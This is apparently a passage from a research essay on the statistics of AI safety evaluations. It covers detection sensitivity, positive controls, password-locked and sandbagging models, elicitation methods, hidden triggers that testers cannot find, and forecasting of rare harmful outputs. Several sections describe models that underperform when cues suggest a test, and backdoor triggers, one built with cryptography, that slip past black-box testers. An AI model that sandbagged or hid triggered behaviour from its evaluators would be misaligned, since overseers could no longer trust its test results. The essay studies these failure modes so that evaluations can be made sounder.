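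SafetyBench, the apparent exception, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that measure whether a model refuses too much. Kaur discloses both facts and defends including the two suites, arguing that people cite all eight to support the same kind of deployment decision. For evidence that a model won't produce harmful output, AdvBench's factor of 14 is the best in the table. All these figures rest on the assumption that prompts are independent, but many suites reuse a few templates. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with real user queries and found that they do not resemble ordinary use.

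### What happens when the pair of hypotheses changes

Kaur mostly sets the safe rate at half the elevated rate because safety reports often claim a 50 percent improvement. Λ changes with this choice. For 520 clean prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1 percent, Λ is 0.77 if the safe rate is 0.05 percent, 0.59 if it is zero, and 0.95 if it is 0.09 percent.

The finding that some rates are out of reach mostly holds under these changes. Lowering the safe rate to zero only halves the boundary, though that can matter in a borderline case. Kaur's summary table marks an elevated rate of 0.001 percent as infeasible with 100,000 prompts. A clean test of that size does fail to halve the odds when the safe rate is half the elevated rate (Λ is 0.61), but it more than halves them when the safe rate is zero (Λ is 0.37).

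The finding that existing suites are adequate at 1 percent is more fragile, because it depends on which lower rate is compared with 1 percent. It takes 915 clean prompts to shift the odds a hundredfold in favour of 0.5 percent over 1 percent, but 4,562 to do the same for 0.9 percent over 1 percent. An evaluator could reasonably see no need to separate 1 percent from 0.9 percent, but then the deployment decision has to determine which rates are compared, and the cost rule does not fit well with treating half the elevated rate as safe. If harm grows in proportion to the harm rate, and deploying a model at 1 percent is 100 times as bad as a delay, then deploying one at 0.5 percent is 50 times as bad as a delay, so neither model should be deployed, however strongly a clean test favours the lower rate.

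With these costs, deployment is worthwhile only if the expected harm rate is below 0.01 percent. An evaluator who considers only two possible harm rates, 1 percent and zero, reaches the required hundredfold change after 459 clean prompts. One who spreads the prior evenly over all rates has an expected harm rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean prompts, and so needs about 10,000. The first evaluator needs fewer because they assumed, before any testing, that the model's harm rate could not be 0.1 percent.

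## Whether the test could have found the capability

All the calculations so far start from recorded failures. A failure is evidence that the model lacks a capability only if the procedure would probably have brought out the capability and the scorer would have noticed it. The probability that a test procedure reveals a capability the model has is the procedure's detection sensitivity. Vets have to allow for the same quantity when they certify that a herd or a country is free of a disease.

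### Certifying that a herd is free of disease

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives two typical reasons for such a survey. A country importing live animals may want a sample of them tested, and a country that has had an outbreak may want to regain its official disease-free status.

Vets who test only a sample can't show that no animal anywhere is infected. They therefore choose a design prevalence, P, the share of infected animals that the survey should be able to detect, which does the same job as the threshold p0. The sensitivity of the test, Se, is the probability that an infected animal tests positive. If healthy animals never test positive, an animal picked at random from a large population at the design prevalence tests positive with probability Se × P. The chance that all n animals in the sample test negative is then

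(1 − Se × P)^n.

With a perfect test, Se is 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a run of failed trials. In the server task, P is the share of trials in which the model would succeed if properly elicited, and Se is the chance that the procedure elicits and records such a success. The table uses a design prevalence of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence.

| Sensitivity | Negative results needed | Upper bound on prevalence after 299 negatives |
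|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 373 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 598 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2,995 | 10% |
| 0% | no number is enough | 100% |

Halving the test's sensitivity doubles the required sample from 299 to 598. If the sensitivity is zero, every animal tests negative whether or not the herd is infected, so a sample of any size provides no evidence.

Vets build this correction into their surveys. *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* describes a Swedish sheep survey that needed 315 herds, because its planners assumed a 95 percent chance of detecting an infected herd and a design prevalence of 1 percent. Dairy researchers in Minnesota used a test for Johne's disease, a gut infection, that detects only 52 percent of infected cows. At their design prevalence of 10 percent, a large herd needs 57 negative cows instead of the 29 that a perfect test would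 require. *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology* excluded herds with too few tests and no positive cows, because they could not reliably be called free of the disease. AI evaluators could likewise decline to call a capability absent when a model has failed only a handful of trials.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the test's sensitivity. For lumpy skin disease in cattle, *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives a blood test's sensitivity as 83 percent in experiments but 59 percent in a first field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials found 75 to 80 percent, so the report assumes 80 percent. At a design prevalence of 3.5 percent, that means testing 106 herds. If the true sensitivity were 59 percent, a country at the design prevalence would pass this survey 11 percent of the time, about twice the intended rate.

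### When every trial misses for the same reason

The formula assumes that the test misses each infected animal independently. Under that assumption, testing more animals makes up for a poor test. *Evaluation using latent class models of the diagnostic performances*, a study of tests for Q fever in livestock, found that the chance of detecting an infected herd rises rapidly with the number of animals tested, even though the tests often miss individual animals.

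Many misses in AI tests have a shared cause. If the scoring script rejects a correct answer because of its format, it will do so in every trial. A limit on computing can have the same effect. UK AISI warns that a fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, so a failure may mean only that the run was too short. No model it tested completed "The Last Ones", its 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview's successes came with a budget of 100 million. An evaluator who made 299 attempts with 10 million tokens each would presumably record 299 failures and report an upper bound of 0.997 percent on the success rate.

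The problem extends beyond one cyber range. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8 percent of the institute's cyber tasks, and 50 million to solve some. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased success rates by about 25 percent.

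Suppose there is a probability b that the whole procedure is blind to the capability. If the capability is present at the threshold, the chance that all n trials fail is

b + (1 − b)(1 − p0)^n.

Adding trials shrinks the second term but not the first, so the total never falls below b. A model without the capability always fails, so if the evaluator starts from even odds, the probability that the capability is present can never fall below b/(1 + b). For a 10 percent chance of blindness, this minimum is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent.

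The table compares two procedures that each have a 10 percent chance of missing a success. In one the misses are independent, and in the other a single cause, when present, makes every trial miss. The threshold is a success rate of 1 percent, and the evaluator starts out considering rates of 1 percent and zero equally likely.

| Failures, with no successes | Probability of presence, independent misses | Probability of presence, shared blindness |
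|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 30% |
| 299 | 6.3% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 9.1% |

The two procedures are hard to tell apart after 100 trials and completely different after 1,000. Possible blindness also raises a certificate's error rate. With a 10 percent chance of blindness, the 299-trial rule certifies a model at the threshold 14.5 percent of the time. If the chance is 2 percent, running 347 trials brings the error rate back under 5 percent. If the chance of blindness is 5 percent or more, no number of trials is enough, and the money would be better spent on checking the procedure.

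A second procedure can help if it fails for different reasons. If each procedure has an independent 10 percent chance of being blind to the capability, both are blind 1 percent of the time, which lowers the limit from 9 percent to about 1 percent. If both use the same token budget or the same faulty scorer, the limit may not fall at all. Kaur describes the worst case, in which the model recognises that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the tests. All the results then depend on that policy, so combining many kinds of test cannot reveal more about the capability than the policy allows.

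### Positive controls

An evaluator can check whether a procedure can detect a capability by running it on a positive control, which is a model known to have that capability. If the task is to retrieve a string hidden on a server, and a model that has broken into similar servers before fails every trial, the most likely explanation is a fault in the test. The failures of the model under evaluation are then very weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

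Controls can also be used to estimate the procedure's sensitivity. Repeated trials with one control measure how often the procedure misses the capability by chance, but measuring failures common to all trials requires many different controls. By the zero-success formula, the procedure must detect the capability in all of 29 controls to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 10 percent of such models, and in all of 59 to show that it misses fewer than 5 percent. These figures assume that the controls are a fair sample of the ways a model can have a capability without showing it.

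Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that a procedure produces a positive result with a capable model and q₀ for the probability that it produces one with an incapable model. (In Kaur's own terms these are models of elevated and acceptable risk.) The value of one failure, in bits, is

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, an incapable model fails 90 percent of the time and a capable one fails 10 percent of the time. One failure therefore divides the odds that the model is capable by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Two independent failures divide them by 81, and three by 729. A fixed set of prompts that distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent needs about 4,400 clean results to match one such failure. Making a test better at distinguishing capable models from incapable ones therefore raises Kaur's ceiling on the evidence from a clean test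 with much less testing than adding prompts does.

An evaluator also needs negative controls, models known to lack the capability, because a high success rate with capable models is not enough to make a failure informative. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, a failure provides zero bits of evidence. This could happen if the scorer passed any confident-looking protocol, right or wrong. If q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, five failures provide 2.92 bits, less than one failure from the procedure with rates of 0.9 and 0.1. Where q₀ is uncertain, Kaur recommends using an upper bound on it, which understates the evidence.

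The calculation is easy to misuse because each trial in Kaur's example is a whole campaign. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again with nothing carried over. Laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on these models.

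### How much elicitation recovers

Researchers make most controls of this kind by password-locking a model, which means training it to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. They can confirm that the model has the ability by using the password, then measure how much of that ability an evaluator recovers without it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team five models, two of them password-locked, without revealing which. Prompting was unreliable, and one locked model gained less from it than some models that had no lock. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance on that task in both locked models. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had worked in earlier studies, recovered nothing.

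One of the locked models underperformed on only one task, a set of hacking exercises. A demonstration from those exercises raised its success rate by 35 percentage points, but demonstrations from other tasks did not change it. This seriously limits testing for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators may be unwilling or unable to write a correct demonstration of the dangerous task, and training on a harmless substitute may not be enough.

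The 35-point gain was also larger than the 13 points that the password restored, so the training seems to have taught the model something as well. Models with no lock gained up to 10 points on ordinary benchmarks. Overestimating a capability in this way is the safer error when trying to show that it is absent. However, the method was tested on only two locked models. It succeeded on both, which gives an upper bound of 78 percent on the share of such models that it would miss, and Taylor and colleagues state that they cannot offer statistical guarantees.

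*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested several methods on eleven password-locked models. Reference-grafting changes a model's internal activity to resemble its activity when it answers honestly. It recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, and fine-tuning did about as well on every model. Adding random noise to the model's weights failed on all eleven. Reference-grafting failed on models with a different lock, which disrupts the internal activity again at each step. Even with eleven successes out of eleven, the method could still miss as many as 24 percent of similar models. It also requires examples of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have.

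Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results from fine-tuning in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The average accuracy of two password-locked Mistral models was 28 and 18 percent after full fine-tuning, compared with 58 and 51 percent when the prompt included five worked examples. This is nearly the reverse of what Taylor and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from a general-knowledge test, which may have been too different from the locked questions.

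They also tested unlocked models that were given instructions and incentives to answer wrongly. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. "Prefill" means writing the start of the answer for the model. The fine-tuning saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

| Model | No elicitation | Prefill | Five examples in the prompt | Noise | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
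| Mistral-24B | 24% | 31% | 16% | 33% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 68% | 73% | 56% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 42% | 51% | 46% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 28% | 20% | 41% | 74% |

Adding five examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 46 points for Qwen and 3.5 points for Llama, but lowered it for Mistral. An evaluator who validated this technique on Qwen alone would have greatly overestimated its sensitivity on the other models. The safest response is to use several techniques and keep the highest score. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network for outside evaluators, lists elicitation experiments as a step in running an evaluation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents careful elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating what a model can do.

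How sensitive the procedure has to be depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators only have to elicit more from the model than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Declare and Justify* that this may require giving evaluators better access than attackers have. For example, evaluators could fine-tune a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. For a system that might cause harm on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that evaluators have elicited its full capabilities.

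### Controls that do not hold back

A model may infer from its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, and so deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". Le and colleagues trained a small model to sandbag whenever the text around a question suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85 percent without such a cue and 4 percent with one, even though the wording of the cues was new to it.

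A positive control that always does its best cannot show how well a procedure works on a model that may deliberately underperform. Suppose the procedure brings out the capability in 90 percent of campaigns with the control but would do so in only 30 percent with the model under test, and the false-positive rate is 10 percent for both. An evaluator relying on the control would believe that each failure divides the odds of capability by nine, but the true factor is about 1.3. After five independent failures, the evaluator would think the odds had fallen by a factor of 59,049, when they had fallen by a factor of about 3.5. If the model responds to tests the same way every time, the failures are not independent, and even 3.5 is too high. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the concern about sandbagging.

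Password-locked controls are better in this respect because they do underperform, but they are still imperfect substitutes because researchers trained them directly to follow a rule. Taylor and colleagues caution that full performance may be easier to elicit from such models than from one that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning and might adapt to the attempt. Sensitivity measured on password-locked models is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to the true figure. Differences between test tasks and real use can also hide a capability, even in a model that performs as well as it can on the test.

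### The CLs rule in particle physics

Physicists have a rule that stops them from excluding signals they could not have seen. They search for new particles by counting events in a detector, but known processes also produce events. Suppose these background processes produce three events on average, and the detector records none. The chance of this is e^(−3), or just under 5 percent, even if no new particle exists. A particle that adds s events on average lowers the chance to e^(−(3 + s)), so an ordinary test at the 5 percent level excludes it however small s is. It would exclude even a particle that adds one event in a hundred runs, merely because the background happened to be low.

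Researchers at LEP, a collider at CERN, introduced the CLs method to prevent this. They divide the probability of a count at least this low if the particle exists by the same probability if it does not, and exclude the particle only if the ratio is below 5 percent. Here the ratio is e^(−s), so they can exclude only particles that would add three or more events. A drawback is that the rule wrongly excludes real signals less often than the stated 5 percent, and so has less power. Some physicists and statisticians also call it ad hoc, because it does not follow from any general theory of inference.

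For a run of failures, the CLs ratio is the same as Kaur's likelihood ratio. With the procedure that gives a positive result for 90 percent of capable models and 85 percent of incapable ones, a capable model fails twice in a row only 1 percent of the time, so an ordinary test would certify absence after two failed campaigns. But an incapable model fails twice in a row only 2.25 percent of the time, so the ratio is 44 percent. The CLs rule requires eight failures to certify absence. In the server task, an incapable model never returns the string, so the ratio's denominator is 1 and the CLs rule gives the same result as the ordinary test.

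The CLs rule makes a difference in multiple-choice tests, where a model can score by guessing. Suppose a model gets 17 out of 100 four-option questions right, and the evaluator wants to rule out that it knows 2 percent of the answers and guesses the rest. Such a model would score 17 or lower 1.7 percent of the time, so an ordinary test excludes it. But a model that knows nothing would score that low only 3.8 percent of the time. The CLs rule uses the ratio of the first probability to the second, which is 46 percent, and correctly does not exclude the 2 percent model. A score this far below the 25 expected from guessing is a reason to check the scorer and whether the model is avoiding the right answers.

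## From test trials to use at scale

Suppose the procedure has passed checks like these and a model fails all 2,995 trials needed for a threshold of 0.1 percent. The result supports a claim about further trials of the same kind, but a developer who releases the model needs to know what will happen when millions of people send it requests that no evaluator wrote. To apply the result to those requests, the developer has to assume that the trials were independent, that the test inputs represent what users will send, and that the bound is low enough for that many requests.

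### Trials that resemble each other

Evaluators often write a modest number of tasks and make several variants of each by changing the wording or the file names. A model that fails one variant will probably fail the others too, so the tenth variant adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants per task and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same task. If ρ is 0, the variants are as good as separate tasks, and if it is 1, they all give the same result. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

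With ten variants per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. 300 trials on 30 tasks are then equivalent to about 158 independent trials, and if none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.9 percent instead of 1.0 percent. At this correlation, 30 tasks can never be equivalent to more than 300 independent trials, however many variants the evaluator writes, but adding new tasks can increase the equivalent number without limit.

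Kaur calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic because it corrects the variance of an average but not the chance of seeing no successes. A fuller calculation lets the success rate vary from task to task. If the rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 1 percent and a within-task correlation of 0.1, a model has a 12 percent chance of failing all 300 trials. The heuristic gives 20 percent, and assuming independent trials gives 4.9 percent. Bringing that chance below 5 percent takes 43 tasks with ten variants each by the fuller calculation and 57 by the heuristic. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the raw counts alongside a bound from a statistical model that lets the success rate vary by task.

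The evaluator also cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because results that are all failures look the same whatever the correlation. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other models that sometimes succeed on the same tasks, or assume a pessimistic value.

Published results do not always make clear what counted as a trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The number could be from four to 20, so the share of harmful responses in the sample was between 0.24 and 1.2 percent. The rate per response is the one that matters for a decision about release,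 because users receive individual responses.

When attempts build on each other, as in a red-team campaign where each prompt depends on the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial. Three failed campaigns of 100 prompts each therefore give an upper bound of 63 percent on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Counting each prompt as a trial, for 300 trials in total, would give a bound of 1 percent. Repeated attempts by an AI agent that keeps notes from one attempt to the next also count as one trial, as do the 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack.

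### Inputs that differ from the test

A clean test bounds the harm rate only for inputs drawn the way the test drew them, because harmful inputs may be almost absent from the test and very common in use. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in another language. If all the test prompts are in English, the evaluator can run a million independent, clean trials and learn nothing about the model's behavior in that other language.

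To apply the test's bound to use at scale, the evaluator needs an assumption about how requests in use relate to those in the test. A simple one is that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.1 percent becomes 1 percent. If some kind of request appears in use but never appeared in the test, the assumption fails for any multiplier.

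Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. A second measure, based on a neural network's representation of meaning, gave 0.19 and 0.055. By other measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so testing on both does not ensure that the tests cover real use.

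Kaur acknowledges that this comparison has limited relevance to dangerous capabilities, because the conversations are a sample of ordinary use and a benchmark of attacks ought to look different. For misuse, the relevant comparison is with the prompts of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger.

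### Models that react to a rare trigger

The language example can be made into a theorem. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless its input contains some trigger. The trigger could be planted deliberately or be an ordinary condition that testers rarely meet. In one example, a self-driving car was rarely tested in snow, but it snows on nearly every trip its owner takes.

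Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and δ the share of inputs in use that do. Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who sees only the model's outputs on m randomly drawn test inputs tries to estimate the average harm in use. For either the safe model or the triggered one, the tester's expected error is at least

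(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the chance that no test input contains the trigger. When that happens, the two models produce identical results, but their true harm in use differs by δL, so an estimate close to the truth for one model is far off for the other. The bound somewhat understates the minimum error. With identical results, any estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 on average over the two models, so a tighter proof would replace the 4 with a 2.

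The product m × ε is the expected number of test inputs that contain the trigger. The table shows how the bound depends on this number when the trigger appears in one in 1,000 test inputs and in half of all inputs in use, and always causes harm. The true harm rates of the two models are then 0 and 50 percent.

| Test inputs (m) | m × ε | Chance that the test misses the trigger | Expected error is at least |
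|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.15 | 86% | 10.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 4.6 points |
| 2,995 | 3 | 5% | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | practically 0 |

When m × ε is at most one sixth, the bound simplifies to 5δL/24, and the tester is close to guessing. When m × ε reaches 3, the tester will probably have found the trigger. The same arithmetic is used to bound a success rate after observing zero successes. However, the tester does not know ε. If the trigger is, for example, a date after the end of testing, ε is zero and no number of tests will find it.

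Srivastava proves that choosing inputs cleverly does not help a tester in the worst case. If the trigger inputs are scattered at random, every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned. But random scattering also makes the trigger equally rare in use on average, so this version of the bound is at most εL/4. With ε at one in 1,000, that is an error of 0.025 percentage points, which would worry few people unless the harm were catastrophic.

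Srivastava uses cryptography to make a trigger that is common in use but that even clever testers cannot find. Whoever deploys the model uses a secret key to attach a valid code to every input, and the model misbehaves only when the code is valid. A tester without the key has essentially no chance of producing a valid code. This result depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also fails if the tester can run the model's code-checking function separately, because they could then start from any code and work out an input that matches it.

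These worst-case results all show that some models would defeat the tester, but Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained models would. Real triggers often have structure that a tester can exploit. For example, inputs containing the trigger may form a visible cluster in the model's internal activity, or the model may behave slightly oddly even without the trigger. A tester who can sample real inputs from a limited release can also make ε close to δ, which removes most of the problem.

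Srivastava also claims that a tester who can inspect the model's internals can avoid the limit by using a probe to detect when the trigger is active. The idea is reasonable, but the proof contains an error. Suppose the probe is right 90 percent of the time, 1 percent of inputs contain the trigger, and the model causes harm on exactly those inputs. The paper's formula then gives a harm rate on trigger inputs of about 9 percent, but the true rate is 100 percent.

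### Certifying a whole family of tasks

People usually make broader claims about a capability than any test can cover, such as "the model cannot write malware". In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of them. They find that the answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance or about every case.

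People may use a model in many environments, each with its own known mix of inputs, and an evaluator may want accurate average failure rates for all of them at once. If the environments have no inputs in common, testing 100 of them takes about 100 times as much work as testing one. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw test inputs from a single blend of the mixes and reweight the results for each environment. An input that is twice as common in an environment as in the blend counts double in the estimate for that environment.

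The cost depends on how uneven these weights have to be. For an environment p and a blend q, Wu and colleagues measure unevenness by

χ²(p‖q) = the average over q of (p/q − 1)².

They choose the blend that makes the largest of these values as small as possible, and call the result V. The number of trials needed is then proportional to

(1 + V) × log(number of environments / δ) / ε²,

where ε is now the accuracy the evaluator wants and δ the tolerated chance of missing it. Suppose each environment uses a different half of all possible inputs, evenly. With an even blend of all inputs, the weights are either 0 or 2, so V is at most 1 however many environments there are. Apart from the logarithm, 100 such environments take only about twice as much testing as one. The method can even cover infinitely many environments if a finite number of them come close to all the rest.

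This result holds for any model, including one with a hidden trigger, because it relies only on random sampling. But the evaluator has to know the mix of inputs in every environment, and nobody knows what mix future attackers will use. Rare events also require many trials. The number needed grows with 1/ε², so estimating every rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes on the order of a million trials, compared with 2,995 clean trials to bound a single rate below 0.1 percent.

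Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an evaluator cannot certify a claim about every input from a limited number of queries. Suppose each input consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, so there are about 1.07 billion possible inputs. One model never produces the harmful output, while another produces it on a block of 2,001 consecutive inputs at a random position in the list. An evaluator who makes 134,000 queries has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block, and otherwise cannot tell the models apart. Knowing that the model is simple does not help, because even a very simple program can contain such a block.

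If the evaluator chose the clean queries at random, they show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 24,000 of the billion inputs are harmful. But some inputs could still be harmful, and one may be enough for an attacker who can search for it.

A few random tests can catch a model's mistakes if its structure spreads them across many inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of yes-or-no inputs contains an odd number of yeses. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, ten random queries will expose a wrong one 99.9 percent of the time. Evaluators who generalise from a few hacking tasks to hacking as a whole similarly assume that a model able to do the untested tasks would also have succeeded at some of the tested ones. This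 is often plausible, but nobody has proved it for language models. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, though they prove it only for simple logic circuits.

### Rates too low to test

Even if the trials are independent and the inputs representative, a low success rate can produce many successes over many uses. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a million uses produce 1,000 successes on average. To show with 95 percent confidence that a million uses will produce at most one success on average, the evaluator has to bound the rate at one in a million. This takes about 3 million trials without a success, or about three for every planned use. To show with the same confidence that the chance of even one success in a million uses is at most 5 percent, the evaluator needs about 58 million such trials.

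A large developer may be able to afford three million short prompts, but three million attempts at AISI's network attack, at 100 million tokens each, would take 300 trillion tokens.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli wrote about programs that fly aircraft or control nuclear reactors. Designers of such systems have required a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

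Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as they remove its bugs. In an experiment with six programs, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures reaches the required rate after 23 fixes. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

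Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and to choose the output by majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 uses, independently of the others, any given two fail together once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. The same objection applies to developers who multiply the failure rates of several safeguards for an AI model.

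They allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can expect to reach the required rate in 16 days. Some uses of AI are closer to this exception than to flight control, because evaluators can run many short prompts in parallel and dangerous requests may be rare in real use. Long agentic tasks can't be tested this quickly, because each test takes as long as the task itself.

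Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that testing alone cannot show such low failure rates in complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, part 7 of the international software safety standard IEC 61508 likewise describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by probabilistic testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warns against overgeneralizing from this. He shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and argues that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

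Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the argument well known in the case of self-driving cars. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a test fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years, and if the software changed along the way, the earlier miles might no longer count.

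Car makers have looked for ways to reduce the mileage. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the proposals and found several promising, but all had missing steps or other serious shortcomings. They concluded that no alternative could fully replace driving on real roads, even though it is not feasible to drive the distance required for highly automated cars.

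### Forecasting from near misses

Scoring a trial only as success or failure discards information about how close the model came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to predict events too rare to appear in a test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost never produce a harmful answer in an ordinary test, but it is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a trillion.

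Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the same source as the queries in use.
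2. Measure each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of queries that score at least as high, and plot the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Fit a straight line through the ten points. Under the Gumbel pattern, the highest scores lie close to such a line.
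6. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Suppose, for example, that this probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. A line through just these two points gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

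| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answers. The ordinary upper bound of 0.3 percent would be correct for a randomly chosen query, but it would not show that someone who sent a million queries would probably find one that produces a harmful answer one time in 15.

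Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once. This risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 63 percent.

For their main experiments, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against larger sets. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the typical error as a factor, converted from the average error in the logarithm.

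| Forecast | Error of the Gumbel method | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

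These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

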